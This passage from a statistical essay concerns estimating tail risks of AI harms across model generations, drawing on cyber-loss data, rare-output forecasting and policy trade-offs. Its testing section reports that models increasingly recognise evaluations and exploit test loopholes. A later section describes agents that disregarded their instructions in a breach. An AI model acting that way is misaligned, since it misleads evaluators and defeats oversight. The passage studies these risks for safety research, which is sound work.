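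Tail exponents are harder to estimate because short regimes contain few events. With five large harms per regime and a $\delta$ of 0.36, about three-quarters of the variation between estimates is noise. I calculate roughly that an analyst would need around 200 such regimes for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the exponents vary. With 20 large harms per regime, about 20 regimes would be enough. If there is only one large harm every two years on average, neither set of data could be collected, so any estimate of $\delta$ has to come from smaller incidents or from other fields.

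Pooling does help with estimating the present exponent, because a given number of old events is more useful when the events come from several regimes. The 20 old events in the earlier example all came from one regime, which may have been unusual. If they had come from five regimes with four events each, they would be worth 7.8 current events instead of 5.6, by the formula that Chen and Ibrahim give for several old data sets. Short regimes still make any one change harder to detect.

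This holds only if the regimes have the same threshold, the same definition of an AI harm and about the same chance that a harm gets recorded. Chen and Ibrahim also assume that all the data sets vary around one common average with no trend, so their order doesn't matter.

Suppose the exponent starts at 1 and falls by 10 per cent with each regime. The average over the first five regimes is about 0.8, but the exponent in the sixth is 0.59. The pooled estimate would therefore be more than a third too high, and more events from the same five regimes would only make the analyst more confident in it. The analyst would also mistake the steady decline for random variation between regimes, and conclude that the next exponent will probably be close to the average.

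Fitting a trend to the five regimes and extending it, as reliability-growth models do for driverless cars, would typically predict the sixth exponent less accurately than the plain average, even though the average ignores the trend and is therefore biased. The extended trend would miss by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the average. With four events in each regime, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.16, larger than the true slope of 0.11 per regime. Even after ten regimes, the slope would be only about twice its standard error.

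### What starts a harm and how far it spreads

An analyst can ask which parts of the old evidence depended on the old systems, rather than discount every old event by the same amount. How often an AI system starts a harmful event depends heavily on its generation, because generations differ in what they can do and what they tend to do. How far the harm then spreads also depends on how many people or machines are exposed, how they are connected, and how quickly someone stops it. These conditions usually change more slowly than AI models do.

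In the WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017, ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, spread across 150 countries and crippled hospitals, banks and transport companies (Eling, *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*). It demanded only $300 from each victim. The attack was so large because it could reach so many connected computers before anyone stopped it.

A simple model makes the separation exact. Suppose a harm of size $x_0$ grows exponentially at rate $g$, and defenders have a constant chance $c$ per day of stopping it. After $t$ days the harm has reached $x_0e^{gt}$, and the chance that it is still growing is $e^{-ct}$. To exceed size $x$, it has to keep growing for $\ln(x/x_0)/g$ days, so

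$$P(\text{size} > x) = e^{-c\ln(x/x_0)/g} = (x/x_0)^{-c/g}.$$

This is a power law with tail exponent $a = c/g$. The number of harmful events that AI systems start affects $\lambda$ but not $a$. If a new generation starts twice as many events and nothing else changes, the sizes of the previous generation's events are still good evidence about the tail, and the analyst only has to estimate the new rate.

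The model also shows when the sizes of the previous generation's harms stop being usable as evidence. If the new generation's harms grow twice as fast and defenders respond no faster, the exponent halves. AI could well have this effect, for example if many copies of a system attack at once. If defenders also use AI and respond twice as fast, the exponent stays the same. The power law must stop holding above some size, because the number of possible victims is limited and real harms can't grow exponentially forever.

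Old evidence about how quickly defenders stop harms may remain usable even when the exponent changes. Suppose defenders used to need ten days on average, so $c$ was 0.1 per day, and harms also grew at 0.1 per day. The exponent, $c$ divided by the growth rate, was then 1. If the first harms from a new generation grow at 0.15 per day and the defences are the same, the expected exponent is 0.67. Without the old value of $c$, an analyst would need about 40 large harms to detect that fall. The estimate depends on the defences being unchanged, which people can check directly.

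### Have the tails of cyber losses persisted?

Cyber losses offer a test of this separation, because attackers' tools have changed many times in two decades. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, studied three databases of incidents since 2001. Advisen and SAS are commercial and record financial losses, and Advisen also records how many people's accounts were affected. The third comes from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), a non-profit that lists data breaches. The table gives their estimates of the tail exponent:

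| Data | Cause | Events in the tail | Tail exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial losses, Advisen | Malicious | 87 | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| Financial losses, Advisen | Negligent | 34 | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| Financial losses, SAS | Malicious | 67 | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| Financial losses, SAS | Negligent | 43 | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| Accounts affected, Advisen | Malicious | 332 | 0.82 (0.70–0.95) |
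| Records exposed, PRC | Malicious | 572 | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) |
| Records exposed, PRC | Negligent | 1,218 | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |

Most of the exponents are below 1, so the theoretical average loss is infinite, but several intervals for financial losses extend above 1. The estimates also depend on the threshold chosen for the start of the tail. For accounts affected by negligence, two methods of choosing it gave exponents of 0.38 and 0.74.

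Eling and colleagues looked for changes by splitting the record at each possible date, estimating the tail exponent in several consecutive groups of events on either side, and comparing the averages. For malicious incidents, the tail was fairly stable, becoming slightly lighter for financial losses. For negligent incidents, it became heavier, most clearly in the number of records exposed after 2016. (These directions come from the paper's detailed results; its introduction reverses them.) Eling and colleagues conclude that heavy tails persist.

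After a correction for late reports, the number of malicious incidents grew exponentially. The separation between start and spread predicts this combination of a fast-growing event rate and a fairly stable exponent. Negligent incidents fit the prediction less well. Eling and colleagues suggest that an internal mistake can expose all the data in a system, while an attacker usually targets a specific part, and that growing storage capacity puts more data at risk. These conditions affect how far an incident spreads, and they changed within a few years.

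The data behind the "persistent" finding also count against only a large fall in the exponent, and smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. If the 87 malicious losses in Advisen's tail were split evenly before and after a known date, the exponent would have to fall by about 40 per cent for a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The 572 breaches in the PRC data would allow a test to detect a fall of about 20 per cent.

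Better reporting could also have disguised a change. To check this, Eling and colleagues compared incidents from the six months before and after American states began to require companies to disclose data breaches, and found no consistent difference in the size of the losses or of the companies. But the results for typical losses have been less stable than those for the tail. The 2022 draft of their paper *Time dynamics of cyber risk* reported a shift towards smaller losses, while the 2023 version found no significant change.

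Other data give a different exponent. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses complaints to the French Gendarmerie and finds a finite average loss, which requires an exponent above 1. These complaints probably come from different victims than those in a commercial database of corporate losses, so each result may be right for its own population. An analyst who uses a published exponent has to know which population it describes.

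Recent insurance claims suggest that the conditions of spread can change quickly. According to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), the severity of its customers' claims fell by more than 50 per cent in the first half of 2025, and claims above one million euros became about 30 per cent less frequent. Allianz credits larger companies' investment in security, detection and response. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026), however, reports rising severity in Europe and the UK. It also reports that AI has helped businesses find vulnerabilities before an attack but has made attacks faster and broader. In the simple model, the first effect reduces the number of successful attacks and the second raises $g$. Both insurers describe only their own customers, and neither figure is a tail exponent, but the size of claims can clearly change within a year.

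### Borrowing a tail from another field

When AI events are too few, an analyst could start from harms that have nothing to do with AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes two ways to do this with *lookalike distributions*, which come from similar processes with better data. The first takes a known distribution, such as the delays caused by conventional warehouse machines, and adds a small chance $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure:

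$$F_{\text{AI}}(t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_{\text{known}}(t) + \varepsilon\,F_{\text{extreme}}(t).$$

In the second approach, the analyst first assumes that the AI system behaves exactly like the process it replaces. The analyst then re-estimates the distribution as data arrive, and switches to a heavier-tailed one if the fit becomes poor.

Perrier demonstrates the approach on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. One simulation draws correlated losses for the three stages. Using AI throughout cut the chance of losses totalling more than 30 from 17 to 5 per cent, but raised the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes from 50 to 63. In the other simulation, the business moves between states such as normal operation and major failure. AI raised the average loss there and increased the chance of a total above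 100 from 4 to 11 per cent. Whether AI made large losses rarer or more common therefore depended on how the model connected the stages.

The heavier tail is also an assumption. Perrier chose the 2 per cent chance of extreme failure and the shape of the extreme distributions by judgement, without data on real AI losses. The forecasting errors that were meant to be extreme are mostly smaller than the ordinary ones, because they average 3.7 while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10.

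Updating the distribution later will correct the tail only slowly. If 2 per cent of failures are extreme, a sample of 100 failures has a 13 per cent chance of including no extreme ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the tests Perrier suggests, measures the largest gap between the observed and assumed cumulative distributions. An unexpected 2 per cent of extreme failures creates a gap of at most 0.02, which the test would usually miss with fewer than about 4,600 observations. Perrier's alternative, the Anderson–Darling test, gives more weight to the tails, but it also needs a sample that includes some extreme failures.

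Estimates of how common very large AI harms are would depend largely on which other field is used as a stand-in. Among the fields used for comparison, interstate wars have a tail exponent of about 0.53, malicious cyber losses about 0.9 and terrorist attacks about 1.4. If AI harms resembled wars, one in 39 of those above the threshold would exceed it by a factor of 1,000, compared with one in 16,000 if they resembled terrorist attacks.

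A power prior could at least make the borrowing explicit, with a low $d$ giving little weight to data from a source that only loosely resembles the new one. The old and new data needn't measure the same thing. *The Scale Transformed Power Prior with Applications to Studies with Different Endpoints* (Ibrahim, Nifong and Psioda, 2023) extends the method to outcomes with different distributions, such as different results recorded by two medical studies. Someone could perhaps use it to combine deaths with financial losses, but they would still have to argue that both reflect the same underlying danger.

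### Records and preserved models

The record of a generation can keep growing for years after its replacement. In the Advisen data, the median delay between a cyber incident and its first notice was 33 days, and the average was 182. The median delay from first notice to database entry was 538 days. Much of that second delay arose because Advisen entered many old incidents between 2016 and 2018, so a well-funded log could be much faster.

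Late entries can also create a false trend. Eling and colleagues reconstructed what the database contained in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. Each time, malicious incidents seemed to be declining in the most recent years, but the decline later disappeared. To correct for this, they used past delays to estimate how many incidents were still missing from each month. The same correction could work for AI harms if people discover new kinds of harm about as quickly as old ones. If harms from a new generation are harder to notice, the correction will undercount them and make that generation look safer than it is.

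Dates need to be precise as well. Advisen dates an incident 1 January when only the year is known. This could place a harm in the wrong AI generation, though it hardly matters in a study of two decades. A useful log would record the exact model version, when the harm began, how large it was at several later times, and when someone stopped it. Later analysts could then estimate $g$ and $c$ separately, which they can't do from a list of final death tolls. The log should also record how much people used the system.

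Investigations can identify the cause of a harm, as they did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. A log of the sizes of harms leaves out their causes, which help analysts judge which old events are still useful evidence. If a harm began with a fault that the developer has since removed, it is weak evidence of how often the next generation will start such harms, but how far it spread may still be good evidence about the defences.

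A retired model can be evidence if someone keeps a copy. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, especially comparisons with newer ones. The company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also write a report on each retired model that includes an interview with the model and the company's analysis of how people used it. The company does not mention keeping logs of use or incidents.

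Keeping a model's weights is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which remains available after being retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use it in the Claude app and others can request API access. The company does not promise the same for every model. Outside researchers therefore depend on the developer's permission to use most retired closed models.

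Preserving old models lets researchers make some comparisons with newer models that the harm record could never support. Suppose an old model takes a certain dangerous action once per 1,000 trials and its successor does so once per 500. Running about 19,000 trials on each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also run tests on the old model that nobody had thought of while it was in service. These comparisons would give evidence about how often each model starts a harm, the part of the risk that changes most between generations.

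Testing an old model again can't show how large its harms would have been. Researchers can reinstall old software and, if the developer kept them, the old safeguards, but they can't bring back the people who used the model, the criminals who were learning to misuse it, or the defenders who didn't yet know what to look for. The model may look safer than it was if researchers test it against today's repaired software, or more dangerous if they test it without its original safeguards.

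## What can be learned and decided within one generation

Researchers can test a model before its release or while people are using it, without waiting for a harm to occur. In three months they can collect millions of its answers. At the working rate of half a large harm a year, seven out of eight three-month periods would have no large harm. But these tests don't measure the tail exponent, so their value depends on how closely a model's answers are linked to large harms.

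### Forecasting a model's rare outputs

Even millions of test answers are few compared with the number users receive. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about 100.

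In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that usually produces a refusal may produce dangerous instructions once in a thousand tries. They call the chance of such an output the prompt's *elicitation probability*, $p$. They can estimate $p$ even if the model has refused every time, because the model assigns a probability to each word it might have written.

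They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should roughly follow

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx c - k\psi.$$

This is a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of a score's rarity against the score. Jones and colleagues fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The line through those two points predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 50.

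The main experiments used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and calculated the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence of instructions. The forecasts used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

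Most forecasts were closer than the average error suggests, since 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These misses probably concern tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was always below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous output among as many as 500,000 prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

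The method assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a billion real prompts is a million times as many as 1,000 test prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they did not have the resources to check. They suggest that developers keep updating the forecast with real prompts after release and use it to estimate how much longer a model can stay in service at low risk.

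Forecasts for real prompts can be much worse. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. This may be because the true tail bends away from the line, or because the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in real use, so the line describes only the common kinds. New uses that people invent after a model's release would cause the same problem.

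One proposal is to train the model further so that a small test accurately forecasts its worst risk scores in real use. The training repeatedly splits a large set of prompts at random into a small part that stands for the test and a large part that stands for real use. It forecasts the worst scores in the large part from the small one and adjusts the model to reduce the error. A model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous, so the method allows only adjustments that lower a prompt's risk score.

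In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training divided the squared error of the forecasts by about 60, so typical errors shrank by a factor of about eight. Training the model only to be safer divided the squared error by less than six. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3. The largest model trained this way had eight billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. The training prompts presumably have to include rare kinds of misuse, so the method can't help with a misuse nobody has thought of.

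### Running the same test on the next model

A forecast describes one model and loses most of its value when people stop using that model, but the test can be rerun on the successor. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran one test on five models. For each of 313 harmful requests, including one for a deceptive email to get people's banking details, they examined the model's most likely answer and 10,000 random answers.

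| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about five of the 313 requests and Phi-4 to about three, so they look almost equally safe. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Phi-4 to 27 per cent. Someone comparing two generations with the usual short test could easily miss a difference this large.

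An AI model judged the answers and could have wrongly flagged some harmless ones. If it did so once in 10,000 answers, it would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63 per cent of requests, even if all the answers were harmless. Olmo's result suggests that the judge was much more accurate. If it was equally reliable for every model, it wrongly flagged at most about one answer in 50,000. Errors at that rate could account for no more than 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

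This test took more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use *importance sampling*. They sample answers from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. Their results matched those of the full test with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would take about 30,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one harmful answer. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even in a test.

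Tests of this kind can mislead in other ways. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a fair comparison between generations needs many wordings. A newer model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, it will look safer than it is, and a forecast of harm based on its test answers will be too low.

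Several steps also separate a harmful answer from a large harm. Before instructions for a weapon can kill 50 people, someone has to want to use them, obtain the materials, make the weapon work and avoid being stopped. Engineers estimate the risk of nuclear accidents by breaking an accident into steps like these and combining their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works for reactors because engineers can largely specify in advance how a reactor might fail. Nobody can do that for general-purpose AI, and there is no consensus on the best method for modelling its risks.

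Such estimates would be rough. If a chain has four steps and the probability of each step is uncertain by a factor of three, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine, assuming the errors are independent. A fall in the tail exponent from 1 to 0.7 makes harms above 1,000 times the threshold about eight times as common, so the uncertainty could easily hide such a change.

Comparing two generations is easier because any uncertainty they share cancels out. If a new model gives dangerous answers ten times as often and the other steps stay the same, we should expect about ten times as many harms to start, even if we don't know how many started before. This would raise the event rate without changing the tail.

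### Vulnerability reports and small incidents

Some evidence from outside the laboratory also arrives within months. For example, disclosures of serious software vulnerabilities jumped after Claude Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026. Epoch AI first counted about 1,500 disclosures by 21 notable organisations for June. A later update (Epoch AI, 2026) put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500. Because organisations revise their entries after publication, the old monthly record also rose from about 440 to 490, so June's total was a little more than three times the record instead of more than 3.5 times.

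Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts reports from all organisations. The number of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities published per month rose from 1,718 in October 2025 to 4,125 in June 2026 and 8,491 in October 2026. The March 2026 figure of 2,926 was a record at the time, perhaps partly because Anthropic and its partners were using Mythos Preview before it was announced.

A rise this large is obvious without a sophisticated test. It became clear within about three months of the announcement, which is longer than the seven-week median lead but shorter than a one-year generation. The cause is less clear. Epoch AI thinks finding vulnerabilities has almost certainly become easier, but more people may also be looking for them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities were running more than 46 per cent above a forecast for the year, and attributes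 this partly to changes in reporting.

Each entry records a discovered flaw, which may never lead to an attack. The harm depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly someone repairs it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of repairs for 629, or about one in eight. Attackers with a similar model could find the flaws that remain. The number of unrepaired flaws, or the number that criminals exploit, would therefore be a better indicator of harm than the number disclosed. Severity scores don't measure harm either, and because they run only from 0 to 10, an analyst can't estimate a tail exponent from them.

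The indicator may be most useful for estimating when conditions changed. A test for a change in the tail works better when the analyst knows that date, and a sudden rise in vulnerabilities could suggest one before any large harm has occurred.

Small incidents can also give an early warning, but only if they have the same causes as large ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the Hugging Face breach is such a case. It injured nobody and did little economic damage, but he thinks that more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument depends on how the agents behaved, so counting incidents would neither support nor refute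 it. It would fail if developers corrected that behaviour before the agents became more capable. In other cases small and large harms have different causes, so fewer small incidents may not mean a lower risk of large ones, as the history of nuclear accidents suggests.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide while the evidence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the *evidence dilemma*. AI can advance suddenly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or unnecessary measures, while those who wait may leave society unprepared. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an update between editions of the report because one a year was not enough.

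Strong evidence of a change in the tail may never come, although the dilemma is usually described as a choice between acting now on weak evidence and acting later on strong evidence. Suppose a government will restrict AI systems only after analysts detect a heavier tail. If a large harm occurs every two years on average and the average regime lasts five years, analysts would detect a halved tail exponent only 28 per cent of the time, and that figure assumes they test after the regime has ended. By then it is too late to restrict the systems that caused the harm, so in practice the government would not act on tail changes.

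Placing the burden of proof on developers doesn't solve the problem, because showing from the record of large harms that the tail has not become heavier takes about as many events as showing that it has. No new model could meet a standard based on that record. A requirement to demonstrate safety before release is therefore workable only if developers can meet it with other evidence, such as tests and safeguards.

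But a government doesn't need proof at the 5 per cent level to make a reasonable decision. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would prevent harm worth $B$ if the tail has become heavier. On average it is worth taking when the probability of a heavier tail is above

$$\frac{C}{B}.$$

If the measure's benefit under a halved exponent would be ten times its cost, it is worth taking when the probability of a halved exponent is above 10 per cent. Someone who put that probability at 1 per cent would raise it to 14 per cent after a single harm of 1,000 times the threshold, and should then support the measure. Someone who started at 0.1 per cent would reach only 1.6 per cent and should still oppose it. With so few events, people's conclusions depend largely on their prior beliefs, and harm data seem unlikely to settle the disagreement within one generation.

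Governments that act at low probabilities will also often act unnecessarily. If they always acted when the probability was exactly 10 per cent, nine times out of ten they would be responding to a change that had not happened. Even with the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in each test, analysts who tested five kinds of harm once a year would raise a false alarm about every four years if nothing had changed. A false alarm can deprive people of a useful system and make them less likely to believe the next warning.

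*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harms are severe. It proposes deferring some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities they require, on the grounds that AI usually improves without large jumps. This is more reasonable than waiting to detect a change in catastrophic harms, since tests can reveal a capability before anyone uses it to cause a large harm. It could fail if progress speeds up so much that there is little time between the test result and the harm.

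Measures can also arrive too late. If a rule takes 18 months to write and a generation lasts a year, the rule will first apply to systems that didn't exist when drafting began. A requirement to filter a chatbot's answers, for example, would do little about agents that run commands by themselves. But Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

Measures that limit the spread of harm should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on which model started it. In the simple model of spread, the tail exponent doubles if defenders respond twice as fast, whatever it was before. A rise from 1 to 2 would reduce the share of large harms above 1,000 times the threshold from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Real defences won't follow the model exactly, but faster responses would probably still make very large harms rarer. Bengio and colleagues call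 a similar approach societal resilience, which includes strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions to respond to new threats.

Companies have already acted without waiting for large harms. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards may have been unnecessary, but the companies could decide to add them before release, which no rule based on the number of deaths would have allowed.

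### Would slower development help?

Slower development would give researchers more time to observe each generation. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. At two large harms a year, two extra years would add only about four events. Detecting a halved exponent requires 13 events, which would take six and a half years to collect.

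The table shows how much the chance of detecting a fall in the exponent from 1 to 0.5 would improve with extra time. The figures are for a regime that would otherwise last exactly one year, an analyst who knows the old exponent (an optimistic assumption), and a single test at the end with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| Large harms per year | One-year regime | One extra year | Two extra years |
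|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 17% | 23% |
| 2 | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 5 | 50% | 72% | 84% |

Two extra years would make the change much easier to detect at five large harms a year, but at the working rate of 0.5 it would still go undetected more than three times out of four. Smaller changes would be hard to detect even at two large harms a year, where three years of data would be enough to detect a fall to 0.7 only about a quarter of the time.

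Extra time would help much more with the faster kinds of evidence. If a thorough set of tests takes two months, the results arrive after the median leading model has lost its lead. In a one-year generation they arrive a sixth of the way through, and in a three-year generation an eighteenth. The AI Incident Database, at its recent pace of about 60 new entries a month, would gain more than 1,400 entries in two years, though with all the biases of news reports. Amodei wants to slow down so that there is time to study current models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". His case doesn't depend on counting large harms, so the small number of extra events is not an objection to it.

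Others think he is asking for too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. His reasons don't involve tail exponents, but a slowdown that long could also give enough time to detect a drastic change in the exponent, at least if large harms occurred twice a year. Detection would require 13 of these harms to occur, which makes it a poor reason to choose a long slowdown.

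In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit the speed of development. None of these measures requires waiting until a change in catastrophic harms is detected.

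Any gain in observation time also depends on how many developers slow down. If only one company does, its competitors can still change how AI causes harm, and the regime may end just as soon. An agreement among the leading companies would help more, but open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by only about four months. If their developers didn't slow down too, they could catch up during the slowdown and then end the regime themselves.
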